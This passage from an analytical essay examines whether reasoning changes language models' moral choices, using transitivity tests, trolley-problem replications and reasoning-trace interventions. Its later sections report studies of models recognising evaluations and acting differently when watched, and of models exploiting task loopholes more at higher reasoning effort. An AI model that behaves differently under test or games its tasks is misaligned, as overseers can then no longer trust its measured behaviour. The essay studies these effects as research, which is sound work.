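Ajayi and colleagues add that the models committed firmly to their answers, with shares near 0 or 1. But the researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which makes nearly every answer look firm. If a model's chance of choosing the happiness fell from 51% at one step to 49% at the next, the change would look like a complete reversal.

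Utility functions allow a more direct test of whether reasoning changed the order. A researcher fits one to the model's direct choices and uses it to predict the reasoned ones. Say the model errs on 20% of direct choices and 5% of reasoned choices, and the fit recovers its direct ordering perfectly. The fitted ordering then predicts 80% of direct choices. If reasoning only removed errors, it predicts 95% of reasoned choices. If reasoning also reversed the model's preference on 30% of pairs, it predicts only 68%:

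0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

The cycle rate could fall from 16% to under 5% in both cases, but the predictions distinguish them. A comprehension effect could also cause this drop.

### Near-ties and options that are hard to compare

A model can fail the ladder test even if its values are coherent, because the steps may be too similar, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. They had GPT-5.5 check whether each step of 146 candidate ladders changed only the intended property. Nine ladders passed on all six steps, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept inconclusive ladders that passed two further checks of their order, so at most nine of the final 100 had six clearly valid steps.

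Options can also be hard to compare. In *Take the Sugar* (2010), which Ajayi and colleagues cite, the philosopher Caspar Hare considers someone who has no preference between two very different things and still has none after one of them is slightly improved. She can't be indifferent in the ordinary sense, because then any improvement would make her prefer the improved option. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning that she neither ranks one option above the other nor considers them equally good.

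Suppose that, in the plant example, one version of reporting the record also saves the office ten minutes of paperwork. The model would nearly always choose that version over plain reporting. It might still have no settled preference between reporting and keeping the confidence, and saving ten minutes of paperwork seems a poor reason to form one.

Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out. If the model chooses improved reporting over plain reporting in 97% of runs, and splits evenly between plain reporting and keeping the confidence, it would have to choose improved reporting over keeping the confidence in at least 97% of runs. A sensible chooser can easily fail that condition if it compares similar options reliably but has difficulty comparing dissimilar ones.

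The ladder test has the same problem because the model has to choose on every trial. If it cannot rank any of the seven steps against the alligator, something else must determine its answers, such as the order of the options or an incidental word. If each answer were an independent coin toss, with 20 answers per step, a curve would pass only about 0.2% of the time, however well the model ranks the steps against each other.

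Reasoning could raise the pass rate here by supplying a rule that flattens the curve, such as "when torn, protect the living thing." A researcher would then have to find out whether the rule reflects a change in how the model weighs its values or is just a convenient way to finish the task.

### Several orderings in one model

A cycle can also arise when each line of reasoning is perfectly transitive. Suppose one-third of the invented model's reasoning traces end in each of these orderings:

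- keep the confidence, urge the colleague, report
- urge the colleague, report, keep the confidence
- report, keep the confidence, urge the colleague

Across all runs, the model then prefers keeping to urging, urging to reporting, and reporting to keeping, each by two to one. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

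Chawla and colleagues propose that language models behave similarly. They tested seven open-weight models on all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks required judgments about which joke is funnier and whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. The other two had factual answers, about city populations and isotope half-lives. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

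They first tested whether a single ordering with independent noise could explain the results, and rejected this in nearly all cases. The violations remained when they held the prompt and the order of the options fixed. The average size of the violations, measured as the shortfall from the strong condition beyond what chance would produce, ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 on the driving dilemmas.

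Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that allows several orderings, each with its own share of the answers. It generally predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering. For the human answers to the driving dilemmas, the main ordering had 59% of the weight and protected children and pregnant women, while another had 26% and protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's answers fit a single ordering close to the main human one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's were spread across almost five.

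A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. That is an inconsistency about a fact, and moral choices could contain something similar. Chawla and colleagues also say they can't distinguish multiple orderings from noise that affects related options together. Options that are hard to compare could produce violations of the strong condition too. The evidence against a single noisy ordering is stronger than the evidence for any particular set of orderings.

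Under this idea, reasoning can flip a model's choice without changing any of its orderings. Suppose the invented model has only two orderings. The first ranks keeping the confidence above urging and urging above reporting, and the second is the reverse. If direct answers follow the first ordering in 60% of runs and reasoned answers follow it in 25%, the model produces exactly the original shift, only because reasoning makes it adopt the second ordering more often.

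A researcher can look for this by asking about all three pairs after the same trace. With separate direct runs, each pair splits 60–40 and 24% of triples are cyclic, almost as many as coin tosses produce. With separate reasoned runs, 19% are cyclic. If all three answers come after the same trace, there should be no cycles. She would have to allow for the model making its later answers match its earlier ones, as with choices and prices.

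### Whether the change carries over to other choices

If reasoning gives safety more weight, the change should appear in other cases where safety is at stake. The noticeboard case was one such check. A series of cases is a better check, because each explanation predicts a different pattern as the danger increases. The table uses the invented model's formula to show how much reasoning changes the log-odds of keeping the confidence when the confidence matters equally in every case and the prompt states the danger.

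| Danger | Weight of safety doubles | Habit reverses | Noise falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | +3 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | −3 | −1.5 | −6 |

The three explanations predict the same shift only when the danger is 3, as in the original dilemma. With a doubled weight for safety, the shift is zero when there is no danger and grows as the danger does. A reversed habit produces the same shift at every level of danger, including zero. Less noise moves the model further toward whichever side it already favoured. If reasoning doubled the model's estimate of the danger in every case, even though the danger is stated explicitly, the result would look the same as a doubled weight, so the researcher should also ask the model for its estimates.

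She should include cases that set safety against something other than confidence, such as stopping an urgent order to inspect a machine. In cases that involve only safety and confidence, halving both the weight of confidence and the noise has the same effect as doubling the weight of safety. The urgent-order cases can distinguish these two changes, because extra weight for safety would move the model toward stopping the order, while less noise would move it toward whichever choice it already favoured.

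Models' preferences carry over to some other choices. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how five models ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to, and separately asked the models for donation advice. The preference and advice rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice involving entities they ranked lower.

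Preferences were much more weakly linked to the quality of the models' work. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. On complex multi-step tasks, preferences made no detectable difference.

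Choosing which of two entities should get a donation is close to saying which one you prefer, so the high correlations are not surprising. A small change in the question can weaken the connection. When Jee and Shaw asked models to recommend a film to a general audience, the rankings correlated at only about 0.3 with rankings from questions about the model's own preference. Rankings from three wordings of the preference question correlated at about 0.85. A recommendation has to take other people's tastes into account, so a low correlation doesn't show that the preferences were unstable. For the same reason, a value's failure to carry over to another decision is evidence against value revision only if that value clearly bears on the decision.

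Slama and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum, and Jee and Shaw asked for one-letter answers. Their results are evidence that preferences in direct answers carry over, but they don't show whether a shift caused by reasoning does too.

### Two opposed orderings can both be transitive

Suppose the researcher asks about all three options in the plant, many times in each condition, and gets these results:

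| Direct answering | With reasoning |
|---|---|
| Keeping over urging: 55% | Reporting over urging: 65% |
| Urging over reporting: 55% | Urging over keeping: 62% |
| Keeping over reporting: 60% | Reporting over keeping: 75% |

Both columns satisfy even the strong condition, and a set of scores fits each of them almost perfectly, but the two orderings are exact opposites. The model could also favour discretion in a hundred further cases where it answers directly, and safety in a hundred where it reasons first. Transitivity would not show which ordering better represents the model's values, or whether a reason moved the model from one to the other.

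## Better understanding of the scenario and other effects of reasoning

A model with the same values can rank the options in opposite orders with and without reasoning if it understands the scenario differently. For example, it may notice the pressure valve only when it reasons. The rankings that result can be stable across runs, consistent across wordings and perfectly transitive. A difference in understanding is still easier to detect than a change in how the model weighs its values, because the researcher wrote the scenario and knows which facts it contains.

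### Three tests of comprehension

The most direct test is to ask the model factual questions about the scenario with reasoning off and on, such as which machine the colleague failed to inspect, who works near it and how likely an injury is. If the valve appears in half of the direct answers and nearly all of the reasoned ones, the model's beliefs differ between the conditions, and that difference may explain the shift in its choice. If the answers match, better understanding is a less likely explanation.

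Asking which machine went uninspected can spoil the test, though, because the question suggests that the machine matters. The model may then find the valve when questioned and still overlook it when choosing. Asking the model to list the important facts avoids the hint, but writing the list is already reasoning. A model can also know a fact without using it, like the version of the invented model that would rate the danger at 3 if asked but ignores the danger when answering directly.

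The researcher can instead add the inference from the reasoning trace to the prompt, stating that the valve stands beside a busy workshop and could injure several people, and then measure the direct answers again. If reasoning only doubled the perceived danger, the direct answers should now keep the confidence in 25% of runs, closing the gap.

The gap may close only partly. Suppose reasoning raises the perceived danger from 3 to 4.5 and the weight of safety from 1 to 4/3, which together also give 25%. The added sentence raises the danger to 4.5 under direct answering but leaves the weight at 1:

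log-odds of keeping the confidence = (2 − 4.5)/2 + 0.9 = −0.35

The model then keeps the confidence in 41% of direct runs. The log-odds have moved halfway from 0.4 to −1.1, so something other than the missing fact accounts for the rest of the shift.

The added sentence should state only a fact. A sentence such as "Safety matters more than the secret here" would give the model a conclusion, and if the gap then closed, that might show only that the model follows suggestions. Even a bare fact draws attention to the danger, so the researcher should add it to the reasoned condition too. If reasoning had already uncovered the fact, the reasoned share should stay near 25%. A fall to 10% would mean that the sentence has an effect beyond supplying what reasoning uncovered.

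Another check is to use cases in which one option is better in every respect, so that no weighting of the considerations can justify the worse option. In one case, the colleague has released the model from its promise and wants the record reported, so only safety is at stake. In another, he has told the model something private that endangers nobody, so only confidentiality is at stake. The table applies the invented model's formula to both cases.

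| What reasoning changes | Keeps quiet, only safety at stake | Keeps quiet, only confidence at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct answering) | 35% | 87% |
| Weight of safety or perceived danger | 11% | 87% |
| Noise | under 1% | 99% |
| Habit of response | 11% | 60% |

Researchers can use the two cases to identify when reasoning has reduced noise or reversed a habit. To tell whether the model gives safety more weight or estimates the danger as higher, they still need the factual questions or the added sentence.

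Some experiments already include checks of this kind. Yuan and colleagues included control items among their honesty dilemmas to verify that the models could make basic comparisons. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, the models nearly always chose the better of two steps on the same ladder, so misreading the options probably explains few of the models' failures elsewhere.

Reasoning may also do little to improve a model's understanding of standard dilemmas. Snoswell and Lazar, who reviewed tests of moral competence, object that most scenarios come with their morally relevant features already highlighted. If a prompt includes "the falsified record could get someone hurt," the model doesn't have to notice the risk itself. In a real maintenance office, the valve might appear only as a part number in a long log, and reasoning could change the choice far more. Snoswell and Lazar also object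 that researchers rarely test whether models recognize when they need more information. After reasoning, the best answer might be to ask what the colleague failed to inspect, but a model can't choose that answer when the question allows only two options.

### Did reasoning make ChatGPT more utilitarian?

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Philosophers use these cases to set the utilitarian aim of minimizing overall harm against respect for individual rights.

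In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put both dilemmas to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, 1,000 times each. The trolley prompt began, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then asked for only a yes or no and the number of people who would die. The number of deaths was a control question to check whether the model had misread the dilemma.

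| | Yes | No | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues took this as clear evidence that stronger logical abilities came with a systematic shift in ethical stance. They attributed the refusals to content restrictions and acknowledged that they had tried only one wording of each dilemma. They also compared two different models, so even a robust difference could come from training rather than reasoning.

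In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment in March with the same version of GPT-4o. The reasoning models were o3-mini and o3, because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. Himmelreich also added GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering. The broad pattern replicated. Himmelreich then ran each dilemma 100 times per model in four versions: the original, one that offered "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", one that described the case instead of naming it, and one that asked whether the act was morally permissible instead of "Should I". The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

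| | Original | Order reversed | Case described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
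| Footbridge, o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

The supposed effect of reasoning disappears on the trolley problem. Without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini always said yes to the original prompt. GPT-4o without reasoning refused that prompt in 21% of runs and gave no clear answer in another 48%, but it nearly always said yes once the wording changed. Himmelreich concludes that asking "Should I" triggered safety behaviour that hid a utilitarian answer.

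That can't be the whole explanation, because the version that described the case still asked "Should I" and got 100%. The advisory question seems to have caused trouble only when the prompt named the famous problem without describing it. GPT-4o evidently knew the case well enough to answer without a description, since the "permissible" version gave none and also closed the gap. So although describing the case supplies missing content, better comprehension doesn't seem to explain why the gap closed.

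#### What refusals hide

Leaving out GPT-4o's refusals would not have revealed how it answers the other versions of the prompt. Its clear answers to the original were 14 yes and 17 no, or 45% yes, compared with 99% or 100% on the other versions.

It is also unsafe to guess what a model would have answered if it hadn't refused. On the original footbridge prompt, o3-mini refused 86% of the time. When Himmelreich reversed the order of "yes" and "no", refusals fell to 52% and "no" rose from 12% to 46%, so nearly all of the lost refusals became "no" answers. When Himmelreich described the case, refusals fell to zero and most answers were "yes".

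In the plant scenario, suppose the model answers directly 100 times and keeps the confidence in 30 runs, reports in 20 and refuses to choose in 50. In 100 runs with reasoning, it keeps the confidence in 24, reports in 72 and refuses in 4. Among the clear answers, the share that keeps the confidence falls from 60% to 25%, as in the original example. But if the model had answered in every run, that share could have been anywhere from 30% to 80% without reasoning and from 24% to 28% with it. Reasoning could therefore have lowered the share by anywhere from 2 to 56 points. Researchers should report refusals as a third outcome and try to find a wording that produces few of them in either condition.

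#### What survives on the footbridge

When the prompt described the footbridge case, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered yes, while o3 answered yes in 43% of runs and o3-mini in 71%. This difference is too large to be sampling error. Refusals can't explain it either, since o3-mini refused none of these requests and GPT-4o nearly always gave a clear no.

It is still a comparison between models, and the model without reasoning is not always the less utilitarian one. When asked whether pushing was permissible, GPT-4o-mini answered yes in 92% of runs and o3 in 9%. Someone can think an act is permissible and still not advise it, so GPT-4o-mini's two answers don't necessarily conflict. But it also answered yes to a trolley prompt that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", which suggests that it sometimes answered without following the question.

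"Yes" in these dilemmas always means acting, so a habit of favouring action would look utilitarian. *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 favoured action more than two older models without built-in reasoning did, although moral norms influenced all three more than consequences did. A researcher could check for such a habit by reversing the lever so that pulling it kills five people instead of one, since a utilitarian would not pull it.

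The original result may also be specific to o1-mini. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which used driving dilemmas, the full o1 model followed much the same pattern as GPT-4o, while o1-mini had an extremely strong preference for saving the larger group. All of these models are old now. The newest one in Himmelreich's study dates from April 2025, so the dispute is better evidence about how to run such tests than about current models.

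### Changes in a fixed model over nine days

Himmelreich sent the original trolley prompt to GPT-4o on 5 March and again on 14 March. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%, a drop of more than four standard errors, although the model version had the same name. Pfeffer and colleagues had earlier found 41.5% with that version. Over the three measurements, outright refusals rose from 1.7% to 13.7% to 21%.

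Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the safety filters that operate outside the model, but can't rule out other changes to the service. OpenAI returns an identifier for the system that handled each request, which might have helped determine what changed, but Himmelreich didn't record it.

A researcher could easily mistake this drift for an effect of reasoning. If she had collected direct answers on the first date and reasoned answers on the second, she could have found a 16-point shift even if reasoning had no effect. Repeating the direct condition on the first day wouldn't have revealed the drift, because the rates were stable within each session. She should alternate direct and reasoned requests throughout and repeat both on another day. Drift then affects both conditions about equally, unless the provider changes only one of them.

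### Regular shifts toward particular values

A mode effect is harder to recognize than a refusal because the model still answers clearly and may give good reasons. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) reported a mode effect across a whole range of values. They gave language models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and converted the answers into scores on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. They compared direct answers with answers to the same questions after the instruction "Let's think step by step".

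Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning moves models toward self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, and toward conservation, which includes security and tradition. The shifts were small. Hedonism rose most, by 0.056, and achievement rose by 0.047. By comparison, a prompt written to raise one model's power score moved it from 0.44 to 0.85. Power fell by 0.014 with reasoning, which fits poorly with a general move toward self-enhancement.

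Zhang and colleagues plot the shift for four models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2, which are several generations old. An instruction to think step by step may not act like the trained reasoning of newer models. The effect also failed to carry over to a second dataset. For two small models, they had made two predictions about which values reasoning could move substantially when prompting alone could not, and neither prediction held.

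One of their findings is directly relevant to the plant. With reasoning, the models' answers became 10% to 14% less sensitive to economic, social and hierarchical pressure in the prompt, but 13% more sensitive to risk. This doesn't show that reasoning gives safety more weight, because the measure counts how far the answers move in either direction. A model that became more reckless when the prompt mentioned risk would also score as more sensitive.

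*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports a different pattern. Across taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI, models without reasoning stayed closer to human intuitions. Models with reasoning tended to choose based on outcomes, as consequentialism does, or on rules, sometimes sacrificing autonomy and privacy. Consequentialism and rule-following often disagree, so this isn't a move toward one moral theory. The reasoning models may have favoured whatever they could state as a principle.

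Other evidence doesn't support a general shift toward consequentialism. In the framework labels that Madur collected, reasoning moved DeepSeek toward utilitarianism, raised both utilitarian and deontological (duty-based) labels for GPT-5.5, and left the other three models' labels roughly stable. The shifts were at most 5 percentage points. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that reasoning traces favoured duties, while explanations written after the answer leaned toward consequences. So a researcher could find either tendency, depending on which text she classified.

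Reasoning doesn't always improve models' behaviour. Yuan and colleagues found that models were more honest when they reasoned, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models exploited loopholes in their tasks slightly more often at higher reasoning effort. The size of that effect varied a lot between models.

### When a regular shift could count as reasoned

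A reasoned change can shift a model's answers in a regular way, so regularity alone is not evidence against one. If reasoning led a model to give honesty more weight, its answers should become more honest in every dilemma where honesty matters. A mode effect that always favoured the honest-sounding option would produce the same pattern. Yuan and colleagues' results are the best test case because they found the move toward honesty in several model families and looked for its cause in several ways.

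Yuan and colleagues asked another model to predict the final recommendation from the reasoning trace, after cutting off the part that gave it away. The model correctly predicted about 97% of honest recommendations but only 53% of deceptive ones. They describe the second figure as chance, and conclude that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain its effect. But the model predicted deception after 53% of the deceptive traces and only about 3% of the honest ones. It was right 75% of the time on their evenly balanced sample, so the traces contained a good deal of information about the decision.

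They also checked whether reasoning made different models honest on the same scenarios. On average, two models both changed from deception to honesty on 17% of the scenarios where either did. If the scenarios contained good reasons for honesty that any model could find by thinking, we might expect more overlap. But a model that is already honest when it answers directly can't change in that direction, so two models whose direct answers differ will overlap less even if they respond to the same reasons.

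Yuan and colleagues propose that honest answers are more stable, and that reasoning moves a model away from its less stable deceptive answers. As evidence, they show that rewording the prompt, rerunning the model or adding noise to its internal activity flips deceptive answers more often than honest ones. Some of this difference would appear in any model that usually answers honestly. If a model is honest in 80% of runs on a dilemma, a fresh run reverses a deceptive answer 80% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time. Those flips cancel out, with 16% of runs changing in each direction, so they can't by themselves make the model more honest. They therefore don't explain why reasoned answers are honest more often than direct ones.

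Yuan and colleagues' most telling result comes from scenarios where reasoning changed the model's answer. They forced the model to choose at various points in the trace, including before it had written a word, and found that the instruction to deliberate was often enough to turn the answer toward honesty. Reasons in the trace can't explain a change that happened before the model wrote them.

The same check would work on the plant dilemma with an open-weight model. Suppose the model keeps the confidence in 60% of runs when it answers directly, 40% when the researcher asks it to reason but forces an answer immediately, and 25% after full reasoning. The log-odds go from 0.4 to −0.4 to −1.1, so slightly more than half of the shift happens before the model writes any reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with filler text would help show whether the rest of the shift depends on what the model writes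 or only on how much. The instruction to reason might make the model attend to the danger internally, without writing anything, but the trace could not be evidence of that.

A reasoned shift should also depend on the reason. The plant cases can test this because they vary the level of danger. A survey like Zhang and colleagues' can test it only if it varies the facts that would justify each answer. In Madur's results, when only a person's demographic details changed, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten sets of scenarios without reasoning and on one with reasoning. We'd expect this if reasoning led the model to set aside irrelevant details, though a difference of two sets could be chance.

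Some considerations may also gain influence because they are easy to write down. Pfeffer and colleagues ask whether more logical models favour utilitarian arithmetic because respect for personal rights is harder to operationalize. In the plant scenario, "three workers could be injured" is easier to reason about than "he trusted me". The researcher could make the second consideration just as concrete, for example by adding that several employees will stop admitting mistakes if the model reports. If this shrinks the shift produced by reasoning much more than it changes the model's direct answer, reasoning had probably been favouring the consideration that was easier to state.

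### Recognizing the scenario as a test

While reasoning, a model may also conclude that the plant and the colleague aren't real and that someone is testing it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) calls this recognition "verbalized" if it appears in the reasoning trace and cites studies that associate it with more refusals and inflated safety scores.

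When a model recognizes that it is being tested, its beliefs change rather than its values. It might give the workers, the colleague and the approval of its testers the same weights as before, and report only because it now thinks testers are watching. This is technically a comprehension effect, and the model may be right that it is being tested. But the developer would learn little from the choice about what the model does in a real office.

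Recent evidence is mixed on how much a model's behavior changes when it reasons that it is being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), as summarized in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), compared reasoning traces with and without remarks about being tested, and also inserted such remarks into traces. They found only limited effects on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. However, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that recognizing the test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions.

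These studies measured different behaviour, so they don't necessarily contradict one another. Keeping quiet about a falsified record is more like a covert action than an ordinary benchmark answer, so small effects on benchmarks are weak evidence that the effect would also be small in the plant scenario.

Researchers can also directly change a model's internal representation of being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) did this and found that safety-related behaviour shifted by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. So a researcher can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model's answer safer, or correct for the effect by subtracting the same amount for every model.

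In the plant case, suppose 40% of reasoned traces mention a test. The model keeps the confidence after 10% of those traces and after 35% of the others, which gives the 25% overall. The traces that mention a test may differ in other ways, so the researcher inserts the remark into traces that lack it and removes it from traces that have it. If the model then keeps the confidence after 10% of the traces with the remark inserted and 35% of those with it removed, recognizing a test accounts for 10 of the 35 points by which reasoning lowered the share, and the other 25 points need another explanation.

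That figure covers only what the model writes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested, but considers it likely that they sometimes recognize a test without revealing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment where models further trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. The researcher should therefore also make the case look less like a test, for instance by placing the colleague's message among routine maintenance requests, and see whether reasoning still moves the model toward reporting.

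## Whether the stated reasons produced the new answer

A reasoning trace about the falsified record might mention that workers could get hurt and end with a decision to report. The danger may have led the model to that decision, or the model may have been going to report anyway and added the danger as a justification. Only the first case could be value revision, because a revision has to come from reasons, but the trace could look the same in both. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change the trace and see whether the choice changes too. This requires inserting text into the model's reasoning, which usually means using an open-weight model.

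### Three tests of a stated reason

The researcher first deletes the sentence that announces the decision, so that the model can't just copy it. Suppose the model then keeps the confidence in 25% of runs, and in 50% when she also deletes every mention of the workers' safety. The log-odds rise from −1.1 to 0, which undoes almost three-quarters of the drop that reasoning caused.

If the share had stayed at 25%, safety might still have played a part. The trace may also include the plant's rule that requires reporting, and either reason may be enough by itself, so she would have to delete each one separately and then both together. Later sentences may also refer back to a deleted one, with a phrase like "given that risk". If she lets the model continue reasoning to repair the gap, it may generate the safety reason again.

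She adds one consideration from the trace to the direct-answering model's prompt, such as "The people in the workshop never agreed to this risk." If the share falls from 60% to 35%, that consideration can move the choice without the rest of the reasoning. The model may only have taken the sentence as a hint, though, so she should also try sentences that favour keeping the confidence and sentences that favour neither option. As with a missing fact, this tests whether the added sentence is enough to change the choice, and the model may have reached its reasoned answer some other way.

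She replaces the trace with irrelevant text of the same length. If the model still keeps the confidence in only 25% of runs, the shift didn't require the trace's statements about the plant.

She can also check whether the answer shifted before the trace gave its reason, by forcing an answer after each tenth of the trace. Suppose the share falls from 60% to 27% within the first two-tenths, but the trace first mentions the workers halfway through. The written mention then came too late to cause most of the shift. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) identifies early commitment like this as a frequent pattern in failed reasoning about conflicting values.

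### What irrelevant text does

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) ran the replacement test on five open models. They used factual multiple-choice questions, so they could measure how much each kind of text improved accuracy compared with no reasoning. The ranges cover the five models and two sets of questions.

| Text in place of the reasoning | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
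|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own trace, tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Most of the benefit came from relevant text in a sensible order. But some of it survived shuffling, so individual words can push a model toward an answer even when they no longer form an argument. A shuffled trace about the plant would still contain "injured" and "report". If the shuffled trace lowered the share of answers that keep the confidence from 60% to 45%, about 40% of the original trace's shift in log-odds would have survived.

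Irrelevant text can also affect answers. Traces about other questions sometimes lowered accuracy considerably, so the researcher should try several replacements rather than treat one as the baseline.

Text in a real trace can also change the answer without being a reason for it. Qwen3-8B put a formatting command for boxed answers in 27% of its traces, which biased it toward option A and substantially lowered its accuracy over the last tenth of the trace. If option A had been reporting the colleague, the bias would have looked like the outcome of moral reflection. Swapping the order of the options would reveal the bias.

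### Swapping in the opposite argument

The clearest evidence that reasoning traces affect moral choices comes from an experiment in *MOREBENCH*. Experts in moral philosophy wrote arguments of about 500 words for each of the two actions in 30 dilemmas. The researchers recorded which action a model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument and had the model choose again. They repeated this five times with three models.

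An argument for the opposite action changed 80.7% to 92.3% of choices, depending on the model. An expert argument for the action that the model had already chosen changed only 1.3% to 9.3%, so the change of author doesn't explain the effect. (The paper's table gives 9.6% for the last figure, and it lists GPT-5-mini where the text names a Qwen model.)

The researchers conclude that the reasoning is likely faithful in this setting. The swaps show that the text strongly influences the choice, but not that the model weighs the reasons in it. The experts were told to end with a clear recommendation, so a model could follow the recommendation and ignore everything before it. It might also follow whatever text appears where its reasoning would be. A control containing only "I have decided to report" would show how much the arguments add.

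The models also had no chance to dispute the inserted arguments, because each one filled the whole space for reasoning. Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models part of the reasoning that had led a weaker model to a wrong answer. The stronger models often repeated the mistake when they had to answer at once, but often recovered when they could continue reasoning. An experiment that inserts an argument and demands an immediate answer may therefore overstate how readily a model accepts bad arguments in normal use.

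### Strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion

A model that responds to reasons should move further for a good argument than for a bad one. The researcher can test this by inserting strong and weak arguments of the same length and with the same closing recommendation. The table shows how often two invented models would keep the colleague's confidence. Both keep it in 60% of runs with no inserted text. Any argument shifts the first model's log-odds by 2 toward the argument's conclusion, while the second model's shift by 2 for a strong argument and 0.3 for a weak one.

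| Inserted argument | Follows any argument | Responds to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, for reporting | 17% | 17% |
| Weak, for reporting | 17% | 53% |
| Strong, for keeping the confidence | 92% | 92% |
| Weak, for keeping the confidence | 92% | 67% |

Strong arguments alone can't distinguish the two models, and both would look highly responsive in a swap experiment.

*MOREBENCH* has the materials for this comparison. For each of 30 dilemmas, experts wrote a low-, a medium- and a high-quality argument for the same conclusion. The researchers used these arguments to check whether their scoring method could recognise good reasoning, but they didn't separate the swap results by argument quality. Ballon and colleagues used shuffled traces, which are a poor substitute because they are scrambled rather than weakly argued.

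Even with these materials, a model might appear to respond to reasons when it is responding to polished writing. The instructions specified low-quality arguments like those of an average middle schooler and high-quality ones like those of a trained philosopher, which probably differ in vocabulary and polish as well as in logic.

The researcher can avoid this by keeping the argument the same and changing the case. The workshop beside the valve is busy in one version of the prompt and has stood empty for a year in the other. Both versions include the argument that the model should report because the busy workshop makes an injury likely. This argument is good in the first version but rests on a false premise in the second. Since the two prompts would also get different direct answers, she should compare how far the argument moves the model from its direct answer in each. If it moves the model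 equally far in both, the model is probably not checking the reason against the facts.

### Moral reasoning against a non-moral task

In a swap experiment, the model reads someone else's reasoning, but Reblitz-Richardson tested reasoning that the models wrote themselves. In each scenario, the model played someone with an incentive to break a norm, like the hospital administrator whose job depends on short waiting times. In some runs, the model first reasoned about what was at stake. In others, it restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. Both tasks had a limit of 512 tokens. The model then had to choose, and Reblitz-Richardson measured the probability of the norm-breaking option.

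| | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the reasoning finished | 8% | 90% |
| Effect of moral reasoning, compared with restating | −7.7 points | −35.0 points |
| Same, compared with a restatement cut off midway | −11.2 points | −32.0 points |

Moral reasoning moved both models toward the option they had judged right in the third person. Text length can't explain this, because the restatement had the same length limit.

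OLMo-3's reasoning almost never finished, so its result mostly reflects answers forced partway through. The cut-off probably didn't cause the improvement, since cutting off a restatement in the same way made norm-breaking slightly more likely. But completed reasoning could lead to different choices. When 16 scenarios were run with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the choice matched the earlier one in 12 and changed in four, in both directions. The two models also finished their reasoning at different rates, so it isn't safe to compare the size of the effect between them.

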